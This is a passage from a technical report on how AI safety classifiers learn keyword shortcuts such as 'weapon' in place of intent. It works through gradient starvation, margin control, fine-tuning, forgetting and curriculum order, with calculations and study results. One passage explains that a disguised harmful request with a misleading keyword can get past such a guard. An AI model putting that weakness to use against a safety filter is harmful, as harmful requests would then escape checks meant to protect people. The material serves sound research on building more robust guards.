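For a fixed share of minority examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar give simulations and a simplified calculation. With enough minority examples, the shortcut's weights rose, overshot the balance point and fell again. This weakened the shortcut's suppression of the XOR rule, which several hidden units learned around step 500. The network eventually classified both the majority and minority groups correctly, although other units kept the shortcut.

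The calculation follows a single hidden unit after the shortcut has settled. It gives the time until the core feature overtakes the shortcut:

time = log(√γ / starting core weight) / (2q(1 − q) · γ), where γ = log((1 − q)/q)

As in the two-feature example, the factor 2q(1 − q) is the pull on the core feature. With a starting core weight of 0.01, reducing the minority share from 10% to 1% makes the delay about 4.7 times as long, and reducing it to 0.1% makes it about 32 times as long. The starting weight matters less because it appears inside a logarithm. With a minority share of 1%, a starting weight ten times as large shortens the delay by about 43%. If something similar holds for guards, a pretrained model that already represents intent would have a shorter delay, but the number of minority examples would matter more.

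Earlier experiments support the idea that a shortcut delays the learning of the core feature. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on core features and shortcuts of adjustable difficulty. Simpler shortcuts generally caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. The strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label had little effect up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. Even when the shortcut was right on 99% of the examples, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

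However, those networks received an unlimited supply of new examples. On datasets of limited size, Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance. They also found tasks where networks learned parts of the core feature and the shortcut at the same time, so learning does not always happen in the separate phases described in the XOR proof. That proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer and a single shortcut. Guards are much deeper, and developers usually fine-tune them on a fixed dataset.

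### Large margins as the cause

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that slow learning can't be the whole explanation, because an early preference for easy features doesn't explain why the network fails to learn a better feature later. They blame the logistic loss (also called cross-entropy), which always rewards a larger margin.

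Their main example is a linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples. The core feature is always right. The shortcut is right 90% of the time, but its values are ten times as large. Each example also has 298 random noise values. The classifier trained for 50,000 passes through the data, long enough to bring the training loss to around one billionth, but it was still right on only about 30% of new minority examples.

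If a linear classifier can get every training example right, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves it towards the max-margin solution, which is the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut's values are large, so a small weight on it is enough for the 900 or so majority examples. The classifier can then get the remaining examples right by memorising their noise.

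Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin solution relies on the shortcut more than on the core feature when minority examples make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise values, and the shortcut's values are large enough. The result holds even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples.

The noise is essential because it gives the classifier something to memorise. The two-feature example has no noise, and its max-margin solution uses only the core feature. Memorisation raises the margins of the minority examples, whose gradients keep increasing the weight on the core feature. Once the classifier has memorised these examples, their gradients shrink whether or not it has learned the core feature. Large language models can also memorise individual training examples, so a guard could plausibly fail in this way. It would then have a low training loss on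 minority examples but poor accuracy on new ones.

#### Margin control

Puli and colleagues propose training classifiers to have equal margins instead of large ones. A classifier that relies on a shortcut has larger margins on majority examples than on minority examples, so a loss that favours equal margins discourages use of the shortcut. They prove that in their linear setting, when there are fewer weights than training examples, any classifier with the same margin on every training example uses only the core feature.

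Puli and colleagues call the resulting losses margin control. Each loss falls as the margin grows to a threshold and rises beyond it. One version multiplies the score by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, another reverses the loss beyond the threshold, a third adds a logarithmic penalty on large scores, and the fourth is spectral decoupling. They show that a key assumption in the original theory of spectral decoupling fails in their linear example. The method still works there, which they attribute to more equal margins.

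Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that in the linear case, for centred data, the penalty is equivalent to weight decay after whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. A shortcut then gains no advantage from having larger values, but training would still favour a shortcut that is right more often than the core feature.

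The most relevant test for safety classifiers used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. Standard training reached 60.1% accuracy on the worst group, and the four margin-control losses reached 67.8% to 69.9%. These figures come from two runs per method, with settings chosen on validation data that included group labels. When settings were chosen without group labels, standard training reached 60.7% and margin control 65.6% to 67.8%, so most of the gain remained.

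Such gains may be smaller than they first appear. On CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues had reported that spectral decoupling improved worst-group accuracy by about 43 points. Puli and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and weight decay for standard training, and chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. Standard training then reached 72.8% and spectral decoupling 81.4%, so much of the earlier gain probably reflected a weak baseline. They suggest that a high learning rate and strong weight decay also keep margins from growing too large. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, also found that the best methods on one such benchmark can do poorly on another.

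The theory behind margin control assumes that the core feature determines every label. This is doubtful for guards, because people disagree about borderline requests and some labels are wrong. A loss that favors the same margin on every example would push the guard to be as confident about those labels as about clear cases.

### Predictions about presentation order

The pull on each feature depends on the current margins, so the order in which examples are presented should affect what the classifier learns. Suppose a developer trains first on majority examples alone. No example contradicts the shortcut, so its weight keeps growing, and the pull on the core feature weakens the longer this stage lasts. When the developer introduces the minority examples, the pull on the core feature becomes strong again, but the shortcut still has the weight it gained in the first stage.

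Starvation can also favour the core feature. Suppose the first stage is balanced, so that the shortcut is right only half the time. The shortcut then gets no net pull, and the core feature's weight can reach 4 without interference from it. If the developer then switches to data in which the shortcut is right 99% of the time, the pull on the shortcut is about 0.018, compared with 0.49 for an untrained network. The network would still learn the shortcut, but about 28 times more slowly at first.

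A first stage made up only of minority examples would not have this effect. In the "weapon" data, a network trained on these alone could learn that "weapon" means harmless, which is also a shortcut. A balanced stage would need the 100 minority examples and about 100 majority ones, and the network might memorise so few examples instead of learning about intent.

These are predictions about speed, so how much they matter for the finished classifier depends on how long training lasts. If a guard gets only a few passes over its data, with a falling learning rate, training could end before it has fully learned the core feature, and order could then make a large difference. With much longer training, the difference should shrink in the linear cases, because their final solution does not depend on the order. That solution may still favour the shortcut, as in the example of Puli and colleagues, and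 a better order would then only delay the classifier's reliance on it.

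## When a shortcut learned early survives later training

When a developer finds that a safety classifier relies on a keyword, further training on better data may remove the shortcut. Whether it does depends largely on how the keyword appears in the new data. In a deep network, it also depends on how far the further training moves the weights.

### A cue that disappears and a cue that stops being informative

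The two-feature classifier again has the score s = w_c · c + w_k · k. Suppose stage one left the shortcut with a weight of w_k = 4. An example can now also lack the cue, which makes k = 0. For instance, k could be +1 for a request containing "weapon", −1 for one containing "recipe", and 0 for one containing neither.

In one version of stage two, no example contains the cue. Gradient descent changes w_k in proportion to k, which is 0 here, so w_k stays at 4 however long training lasts, while w_c grows. When the cue returns and points the wrong way, the margin is w_c − 4, so the classifier gets these examples wrong until w_c passes 4. By then it assigns the correct label 98% probability on every stage-two example, and a developer who watched only the stage-two loss might have stopped training much earlier. Weight decay shrinks w_k, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay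 of 0.01, both ordinary values for fine-tuning a language model, 10,000 steps remove about 0.1% of it.

In the other version, every example contains the cue, but the cue is right only half the time. The pull on the shortcut is then:

pull on w_k = 0.5 · (1 − σ(w_c + w_k)) − 0.5 · (1 − σ(w_c − w_k))

If the core weight is still 0, the pull on the shortcut's weight is about −0.48, close to the strongest possible. If the core weight is already 10, the pull is only about −0.001, because even the examples with a misleading cue have a margin of 6. This is gradient starvation again, but now the core feature slows the unlearning of the shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.1, halving the shortcut's weight takes about 50 steps when the core weight starts at 0 and about 220,000 when it starts at 10.

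The leftover weight on the cue has little effect when the core feature is clear. With a weight of 10 on the core feature and 4 on the cue, flipping the cue changes the predicted probability by only about 0.002. But if a disguised request gives the core feature a value of only 0.2, the core feature adds 2 to the score, a misleading cue subtracts 4, and the classifier labels a harmful request harmless.

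New clean training data that never mentions weapons leaves the keyword's weight unchanged, while clean data that mentions weapons under both labels lowers it. The harmless twins in HaloGuard's training data are of the second kind.

### What a convex loss erases

The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex, so it has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. Stage one only sets the weights from which stage two starts. Along any direction that the stage-two data constrain, gradient descent moves toward the same value from every starting point, so enough training erases the effect of stage order. Along a direction that the data don't constrain, such as that of the missing cue, the loss is flat and the weights keep their value from stage one.

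The uninformative cue has an exact solution. Let m be either w_c + w_k, the margin when the cue is right, or w_c − w_k, the margin when it is wrong. Each of the two changes at the rate 1/(1 + exp(m)), whatever the other does, so (treating the steps as very small):

m + exp(m) = its value at the start of stage two + learning rate × steps

Both margins grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the gap between them, 2w_k, shrinks to zero. Starting from a core weight of 10 only delays this, but the delay is very long because the last term has to outgrow exp(14), about 1.2 million, before the margins become equal.

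"Enough training" also depends on when training stops. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) studies a linear classifier that trains to convergence on one dataset after another with very weak regularisation, where the classifier can get every example right. Each stage then amounts to a projection, a rule that *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) also sets out:

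new weights = the weights closest to the old ones that give every example of the new stage a margin of at least 1

For the uninformative cue, this rule moves the weights from w_c = 0 and w_k = 4 to w_c = 2.5 and w_k = 1.5, so the shortcut keeps over a third of its weight. Weights that start at w_c = 10 and w_k = 4 don't change, because every margin is already large enough. Some effect of stage one can therefore survive in a convex model if training stops once the weights are good enough.

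Plain gradient descent behaves differently. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) studies training that cycles repeatedly through several datasets, with a fixed number of steps per stage on the unregularised logistic loss. If one linear classifier can fit all the datasets, the weights converge to the max-margin direction for the combined data, as they would if the classifier trained on everything at once. Returning to the old data thus removes the effect of order in this setting, but guard developers usually run each stage once.

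The loss of a deep network isn't convex and has many low regions. Networks in different regions can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. Gradient descent usually settles near where it starts, and the second stage starts where the first ended. A shortcut learned in the first stage could therefore survive a long second stage, even if a better solution exists elsewhere.

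### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fine-tuning on clean data removes a shortcut from an image classifier. The researchers added an artificial cue to part of a training set. In one version, CIFAR-10 photographs contained a small box whose position indicated the class. In another, the box's colour and position together indicated which of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes a photograph belonged to. A third version joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture of clothing that always went with its class.

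The cue was never wrong in training. In "60% cue data", 60% of the images had a correct cue and the rest had none. A network trained first on 47,500 images from this mix, then on 2,500 others without any cue. The second stage corresponds to the case in the two-feature example where the cue is missing.

Lubana and colleagues then measured accuracy on four versions of the test images: with the correct cue, no cue, a random cue, and the correct cue on a random photograph. In the last test, they counted an answer as correct if it matched the cue, so a high score indicates that the model relied on the cue.

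After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at a medium learning rate, the network classified 75.7% of the images correctly without the box. With a box indicating a random class, accuracy fell to 23.6%. When the photograph was random instead, the network gave the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. It could recognise the objects fairly well, but still followed the box when the box and photograph disagreed. A test set without boxes would have shown only the 75.7% accuracy. Similarly, a guard developer who removes "weapon" from both the new training data and the new test data would not see that the guard still relies on the word.

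The first stage clearly helped the network, since one trained from random weights on the 2,500 clean images reached only 47.5%. But the network trained from random weights did not use the box at all, so the developer in this experiment had to choose between useful features that came with a shortcut and weaker features without one.

This is strong evidence that a shortcut can survive a clean second stage. It is weaker evidence about order, because the study didn't train a network on the same 50,000 images shuffled together. About 57% of those images would contain the box, and it would always indicate the correct label, so that network would probably rely on it too.

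#### The straight line between two networks

To explain when fine-tuning changes what a network relies on, Lubana and colleagues used linear mode connectivity. Take two trained networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and mix the weights:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₁ + t · θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

The networks are linearly connected if the loss of the mixed network never rises above the corresponding mix of the two original losses. Otherwise, there is a barrier between them. Units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so a fair test first reorders one network's units to match the other's.

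Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks with a barrier between them must rely on different features. They proved this for networks with one hidden layer and features of unequal complexity, and tested it in larger image networks. Fine-tuning for 100 passes at a small or medium learning rate left the network linearly connected to its earlier self, and the two responded in much the same way to changes in the cue. A large learning rate produced a barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue. (Separate fine-tuning runs of BERT, a language model, can also end in regions with a barrier between them.)

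The effect of the learning rate is hard to explain with the linear example, in which a missing cue keeps its weight at any learning rate. In a deep network, the same weights probably help to detect both the cue and other features, so large steps that change the other features also disrupt detection of the cue. These steps also destroy useful features. With only 2,500 clean images, a large learning rate removed most of the reliance on the cue, but accuracy without the cue was often poor. Lubana and colleagues compare the process to training from scratch.

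The one exception was when every image in stage one had the cue. Fine-tuning then changed the network's behaviour even at a small learning rate. The network had learned nothing about the photographs, so it had to learn new features to fit the clean images. A perfect shortcut in the first stage was therefore easier to displace than a partial one. CIFAR-10 showed a milder form of this effect after fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. Raising the share of cue images from 60% to 90% raised accuracy with a random cue from 23.6% to 49.6%. The other two datasets did not show this trend. A guard is unlikely to benefit from the exception, because its language model already represents much more than one keyword before fine-tuning begins.

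#### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier goes with a change of features, a developer could try to create one deliberately. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, adds two terms to the usual loss on the clean images:

- **A barrier term.** At each step, the program picks a random point on the line between the current weights and the stage-one weights, and pushes the loss on the cue images at that point towards 1.
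- **An invariance term.** For each class, this pulls the average internal representation of images with the cue towards that of images without it.

The table shows test results in percent for CIFAR-10 with 60% cue data. A network that ignored the box would score about the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last.

| Second stage | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Follows cue on random photograph |
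|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| New last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| New last layer, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

The new method almost removed the reliance on the box and lowered accuracy by less than two points. It did less well on CIFAR-100, where the network trained with 90% cue data still followed the cue on 46% of the random photographs.

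Both the barrier term and the invariance term matter. On CIFAR-100 with 60% cue data, the network without the barrier term followed the cue on 81.6% of the random photographs. Without the invariance term, the network sometimes learned to use the cue in reverse. On the photographs joined to clothing, with 80% cue data, such a network scored 71.3% without the cue and only 20.1% with the correct cue.

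The method needs examples with and without the cue, so a guard developer would have to know the keyword. A developer who knows it could instead write requests that contain the keyword under both labels, as the two-feature example suggests. None of the methods in the comparison trains on such data, so it is unclear whether adding the barrier term would improve on training with that data alone.

The weak result from retraining only the last layer fits other evidence that a shortcut is not stored in one place. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image networks in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a shortcut. The two networks shared some blocks of layers, which let the researchers measure how much each block contributed to the shortcut's damage. No single block accounted for all of it. Early layers mostly encoded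 the shortcut, while later layers mostly lost features useful on clean data. A new last layer can't recover a feature that the layers below no longer pass on. However, the pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures, so a guard developer can't use it to decide which layers to retrain.

### Learning the harder feature first

A developer might try to avoid the problem by teaching the network the core feature before introducing the shortcut. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied what reversing the order does inside a network. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network had a separate output for each feature and learned both perfectly.

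They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. When the network trained on both features together, the easy one dominated, even though the outputs were equally accurate. Training on the easy feature first made almost no difference, because the network learns that feature first anyway. Training on the hard feature first reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

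Part of the remaining gap came from the measurement method. A network can compute the hard feature through many intermediate patterns, so Lampinen and colleagues also counted the variation that came from any pattern of the four relevant entries. By this measure, the gap disappeared after hard-first training, and the hard feature sometimes had a slight lead, but a large gap remained after simultaneous training. So the easy feature seems to dominate both because of learning order and because there are more ways to represent a hard feature.

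Training order therefore had a lasting effect on the representation but not on behaviour. This is a kind of path dependence, but not a change in shortcut reliance, because the two features had separate outputs and never competed to predict one label the way "weapon" and intent do. The difference in representation could still affect later training. Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour more available features, and a feature that takes up more of the last layer is probably more available to the next stage of training. If so, hard-first training might reduce a later preference for the shortcut, but this experiment did not test that.

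### Critical periods

In animals, a critical period is a stage of early development in which a temporary loss of input does permanent damage. Covering a young kitten's eye can leave that eye with poor vision for life. Earlier work found a similar effect in image networks first trained on blurred pictures. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto looked for the simplest network that shows the effect in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023).

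A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation function between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss is not convex in the separate weights. When training starts from small weights, the size σ of a component of the combined matrix changes at a rate proportional to:

D · σ^(2 − 2/D)

where D is the number of layers. With one layer, the rate does not depend on σ. With three layers, a component that is ten times as strong learns about 22 times as fast under the same pull. Early learning thus speeds up further learning of the same component, which gives whatever the network learns first an advantage that grows with depth.

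Kleinman and colleagues first used a network with two parallel pathways, roughly like two eyes, and stopped one pathway from learning for 150 passes through the data. When they did this at the start of training, the other pathway learned every feature. An interruption midway through training affected only features the network had not yet learned, and a late one had almost no effect. The finished network computed the same function in every case, so timing changed only how the features were divided between the pathways.

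In a second experiment, the first stage of training did lower accuracy on unseen data. The network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 of its entries. The final table had a simple structure with five components, while the table used in the first stage had ten. After a long enough first stage, networks with two or three layers filled in the missing entries less accurately than networks trained on the final table alone, even though both had 30,000 passes on that table. The drop in accuracy was larger with three layers. A one-layer network showed no effect, but only because it never learned to fill in missing entries.

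The damage disappeared when the final stage had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries. With few entries, many tables fit the known values, and the components left over from stage one survived because they didn't conflict with those values. More entries ruled those tables out. As in the case of the missing cue, what survived from earlier training depended on the later data.

The harm came from moving from a complex first task to a simpler one, and a first task with two or five components did no harm. A keyword is usually simpler than intent, so a classifier that learns keywords first goes from a simpler task to a more complex one. These results support the general claim that early training can have lasting effects in deep networks, but they don't imply that learning a simple shortcut first will cause harm.

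### Early training in larger models

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) found that early training can have a lasting effect that depends on network size. They trained small image networks on random labels for 30,000 steps, then mostly on the true labels for 120,000 more. Narrow networks ended with lower accuracy on the real task than networks trained on it from the start, while wide networks showed hardly any difference. The early stage was still affecting what the narrow networks could learn even though, by the end, the networks no longer reproduced most of the random labels.

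Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or another source, such as computer code or German, and the second half was always 75% English. The models that began with another source ended with a higher loss on English text at all three sizes. But English made up only about 38% of their training, compared with 88% for the models that began with English. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for the loss to largely converge, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. A shuffled run with the same total amount of English would have been a better control.

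*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two language models, OLMo and T5, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering a question differently when it is reworded. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This fits the idea that early tendencies survive, but OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, and pretraining is far longer than fine-tuning, so the result does not isolate the effect of coming first. The main experiments also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Keeping those weights fixed may help preserve earlier tendencies.

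### Forgetting

Later training can also erase what a network learned earlier. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. It could remove a guard's keyword shortcut, but it could also undo the effect of a carefully balanced first stage of training.

A direct comparison of two training orders in a language model showed strong forgetting. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued the pretraining of a 1-billion-parameter model on web text and safety text, with 500 million tokens (pieces of words) of each. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. One copy of the model was trained on the safety text last and another was trained on it first. Both then had the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by the same training on people's preferences between answers, which had the side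 effect of making them refuse fewer harmful requests.

On three sets of harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 percentage points in the model copy trained on the safety text last. It fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points in the copy trained on it first, close to the drops in models trained only on web text. The content and amount of training were the same, so the order caused the difference. The earlier safety text lost most of its influence after the model was trained on an equal amount of other text.

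The same study shows that ordinary tests can miss such an influence. After supervised fine-tuning, a model whose last pretraining text was safety text and one whose last text was web text differed by only about one point in refusal, general ability and instruction following. The same preference training then lowered their refusal rates by 24.0 and 32.2 points, respectively. The difference shrank as the last text became smaller relative to the earlier pretraining, from 9.1 points at about 1% to about 0.5 points at 0.01%. The model trained on safety text also refused more harmless prompts, so it kept a broad tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about harm.

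#### Behaviour changes before representations

An experiment with an artificial language helps to explain how a model can change its behaviour but keep the features behind the old behaviour. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from a grammar with several levels of rules, much as a real grammar builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. They pretrained a model on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only half the rules.

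The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but its internal representation of them barely changed. When one appeared in the input, the model still treated it as equivalent to the rules that remained in use and predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. It lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The deleted rules never appeared in the fine-tuning inputs, so fine-tuning gave no direct signal about them, just as it gave none about the missing cue. Their representation eventually changed because random variation in the updates slowly moved the weights.

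The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate, η. The time until the behaviour changes is proportional to 1/η, and the time until the representation breaks down is proportional to 1/η². Raising the learning rate tenfold therefore speeds up the first process about 10 times and the second about 100 times. This may partly explain why only a large learning rate removed the box cue in the image experiments, although those networks were of a different kind. Weight decay made the representation break down sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the breakdown. A model trained on text in two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed the same separation between fast and slow forgetting.

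Other studies find traces of training order in the network itself. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trains language models on six datasets in sequence, then uses a linear probe on their activations to distinguish information in the first dataset from information in the last. The probe was about 85% accurate for a model with 8 billion parameters, but no better than chance when the six datasets were mixed from the start. *Commutator Memory* (2026) compares models that received the same two updates in opposite orders, and finds a component in the weights whose sign depends on which update came first. Neither result shows that training order changes which cue a model relies on, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

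A trace can nevertheless affect later learning. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language, switched them to another until they had lost the first, then retrained them on the first. These models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models without the early exposure, and 12.8% fewer than models that had started with a third language. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers. If guards behave similarly, a guard that has apparently unlearned a keyword could relearn it faster than a fresh model would learn it if later training data brought back the old correlation.

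## What changes when the same examples are shown in a different order

Many experiments on staged training change the data between stages, but changing only the order of a fixed training set can also strengthen or weaken a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. The effect depends largely on how large the training steps still are when the minority examples arrive.

### A difficulty score and a schedule

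*Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP* (Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues, 2026) divides a curriculum into a difficulty function and a scheduler. The difficulty function scores each example, and the scheduler uses the scores to set how much each example contributes to training at each stage.

They classify difficulty functions by whether the score needs information about the task, such as labels, and whether it needs a model. For a safety classifier the choice matters, because two scores can put the same minority example at opposite ends of the order. "Which weapon did Roman foot soldiers carry?" would probably fare as follows:

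- Text length needs neither labels nor a model. The question is short, so it counts as easy.
- Perplexity, which measures how surprising a language model finds a text, needs a model but no labels. The question is ordinary English, so it again counts as easy.
- Disagreement between human annotators needs labels but no model. Hardly anyone would call the question harmful, so it counts as easy.
- The loss of a model trained on the task needs both. If that model relies on "weapon", the question counts as hard.

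Toborek and colleagues surveyed 107 curricula for language tasks, and scores that need both labels and a model were the most common.

Schedules that move from easy to hard examples differ in whether they keep showing the easy ones. A one-pass schedule splits the sorted data into stages and trains on one stage at a time. If the stages are equal, it shows every example equally often and changes only the order. A cumulative schedule keeps the easier examples as it adds harder ones, so besides changing the order, it shows easy examples more often than hard ones.

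### How a loss-based score can sort by shortcut

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that early losses can depend on the shortcut alone. Let β_s be the strength of the shortcut, β_c the strength of the core feature and α the share of majority examples. Their result needs this condition:

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

With 95% majority examples, the condition holds if the shortcut is more than about 11% stronger than the core feature. When it holds, the loss at the network's expected margin early in training is below 0.69 (the loss at a margin of 0) for every majority example and above 0.69 for every minority example. Sorting from lowest to highest by this loss would put every minority example after all the majority examples, however clear the minority example's core feature is.

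The proof covers very wide networks on simplified data, and only for some initial period of training. Fazla and Hashemi also measured difficulty on Waterbirds, using a common score based on the size of a model's errors. The scores of individual images changed considerably when the model trained on pictures without backgrounds, so an ordinary bird can count as difficult just because of its background. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang and Dziugaite, 2023) had already proved that a network's early outputs can separate the examples with spurious features.

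Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 requests, 500 of which are minority examples, by such a loss into ten stages of 1,000. All 500 minority examples land in the last stage, so the word "weapon" predicts the label perfectly throughout the first nine.

With a one-pass schedule, the last stage contains 500 majority and 500 minority examples, so the word predicts the correct label half the time. With a cumulative schedule, the last stage contains all 10,000 requests, and the word predicts the correct label 95% of the time. If every stage of the cumulative schedule has the same number of steps, minority examples make up only 0.5% of everything the classifier sees, compared with 5% under shuffling, so the schedule changes the proportions of the examples as well as their order.

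Gradient starvation predicts that the classifier will rely heavily on the word after nine such stages. Suppose that in the two-feature classifier the shortcut's weight has reached 4 while the core feature's weight is still near 0. In the last stage, the pull on the shortcut is then −0.48 with the one-pass schedule and −0.03 with the cumulative one, so the one-pass schedule would start to unlearn the shortcut about 15 times as fast.

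Sorting by loss should therefore make the classifier rely on the shortcut for most of training, and the last stage should determine how much of this reliance remains. Fazla and Hashemi used separate scores for the core and spurious features to select a small training set with both kinds of example, but they did not test a curriculum.

### Curricula and ordinary accuracy

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained over 25,000 image classifiers to test whether ordering examples by difficulty improves accuracy, but they did not examine shortcuts. Similar networks learned the images in much the same order when the data was presented randomly. Showing the hardest images first made a network learn hard images sooner, so the order in which examples are shown can change the order in which they are learned. Showing the easiest first changed little, presumably because networks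 tend to learn those first anyway.

They then compared 180 cumulative schedules, each with the easiest images first, the hardest first, or a random order. The random order is a control, because its training set grows at the same pace without sorting. After 35,200 training steps, none of the three orders did significantly better than ordinary shuffled training.

Easy-first training did help when the networks had only 1,760 or 352 steps, and when some labels were wrong. Both conditions are relevant to guards, which often train for only a few passes over data with labelling mistakes.

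However, a developer who postpones high-loss examples to keep labelling mistakes out of early training would probably postpone minority examples too, because both have a high loss early in training. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) analyses the two cases with the same simplified model, in which the network first fits the clean examples in one case and the majority group in the other.

Some apparent effects of order have another cause. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) examined curricula that give each example a changing weight in the loss. These curricula helped just as much when the weights were assigned to the wrong examples. The benefit came from the weights growing during training, and it disappeared once Adam was properly tuned. A comparison of orders therefore needs a well-tuned shuffled run as its baseline.

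Order can also have effects that don't show up in accuracy or loss. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) pretrained language models on the same text in random order and in three sorted orders, one of them by word frequency. The models went through the same broad phases of learning each time, and the order mainly changed which texts they saw in each phase. That could still matter a great deal for a shortcut, because if a phase has no minority examples, nothing in it contradicts the link between the word and the label.

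### When order leaves a trace

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) works out exactly how order affects a one-layer student network. A teacher network sets the labels using only half of the inputs. The other half are noise, and easy examples contain less noise.

When the student saw each example only once, easy-first training sped up learning but had little effect on final performance. In some settings hard-first training also beat shuffling, and with large starting weights it was the best of the three orders. This may partly explain why curriculum experiments have produced such conflicting results.

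When Saglietti and colleagues trained the student to convergence in every stage, the earlier stages had no effect. The loss was convex and included a penalty on large weights, so its minimum depended only on the data in the last stage. To make the earlier stages matter, the researchers had to add a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's solution.

The irrelevant inputs in this theory do not correlate with the label, so none of them can serve as a shortcut. The convergence argument still applies to the 10,000 sorted requests if the classifier is linear and has the same kind of weight penalty. A cumulative schedule ends on the full dataset, so the classifier would end with the same weights as one trained on shuffled data. A one-pass schedule ends on 1,000 requests in which the word does not correlate with the label. That classifier should rely on the word less than one trained on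 shuffled data, even though it learned to rely on the word over the previous nine stages.

In deep networks, whose loss is not convex, the order of examples can determine whether the network learns a task in reasonable time. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) studies a task where the label is the product of a few inputs, each +1 or −1. Some examples are sparse, which makes the relevant inputs easier to find. A network learns the task faster if it sees the sparse examples first. If the same examples are shown in random order, the task is about as hard as it would be without the sparse ones.

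### Exceptions at the end

The closest test of the sorting prediction comes from psychology. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of eight bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in three features, one of which gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. In this report's terms, sorting by that feature is a shortcut, and the two exceptions are minority examples.

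Training had five blocks of 48 trials. From the first block to the last, the share of exceptions rose from 0 to 50% in one group, fell from 50% to 0 in a second, and stayed at 25% in a third. All groups saw each bug equally often. The researchers also trained one small network per participant on the same sequence of trials that participant saw, and identified the strategy each person and network used at the final test. The table gives the results in percent.

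| Order | People: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions mostly late | 65.3 | 22.2 | 51.4 | 19.4 |
| Constant mix | 44.4 | 30.2 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Exceptions mostly early | 19.4 | 56.9 | 29.2 | 58.3 |

Both people and networks were least likely to rely on the rule alone when the exceptions came late. This counts against a simple version of the prediction, in which postponing minority examples always increases reliance on the shortcut. The result fits the calculation for the one-pass schedule, which also ends with a stage that is half minority examples.

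The result is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. The share of people using only the rule was 8 points lower with late exceptions than with the constant mix. The share using correct strategies was 21 points higher, and the other 13 points came from fewer people guessing or following another wrong rule. Among networks, the rule-only share was 20 points lower, but only half of that drop became correct strategies.

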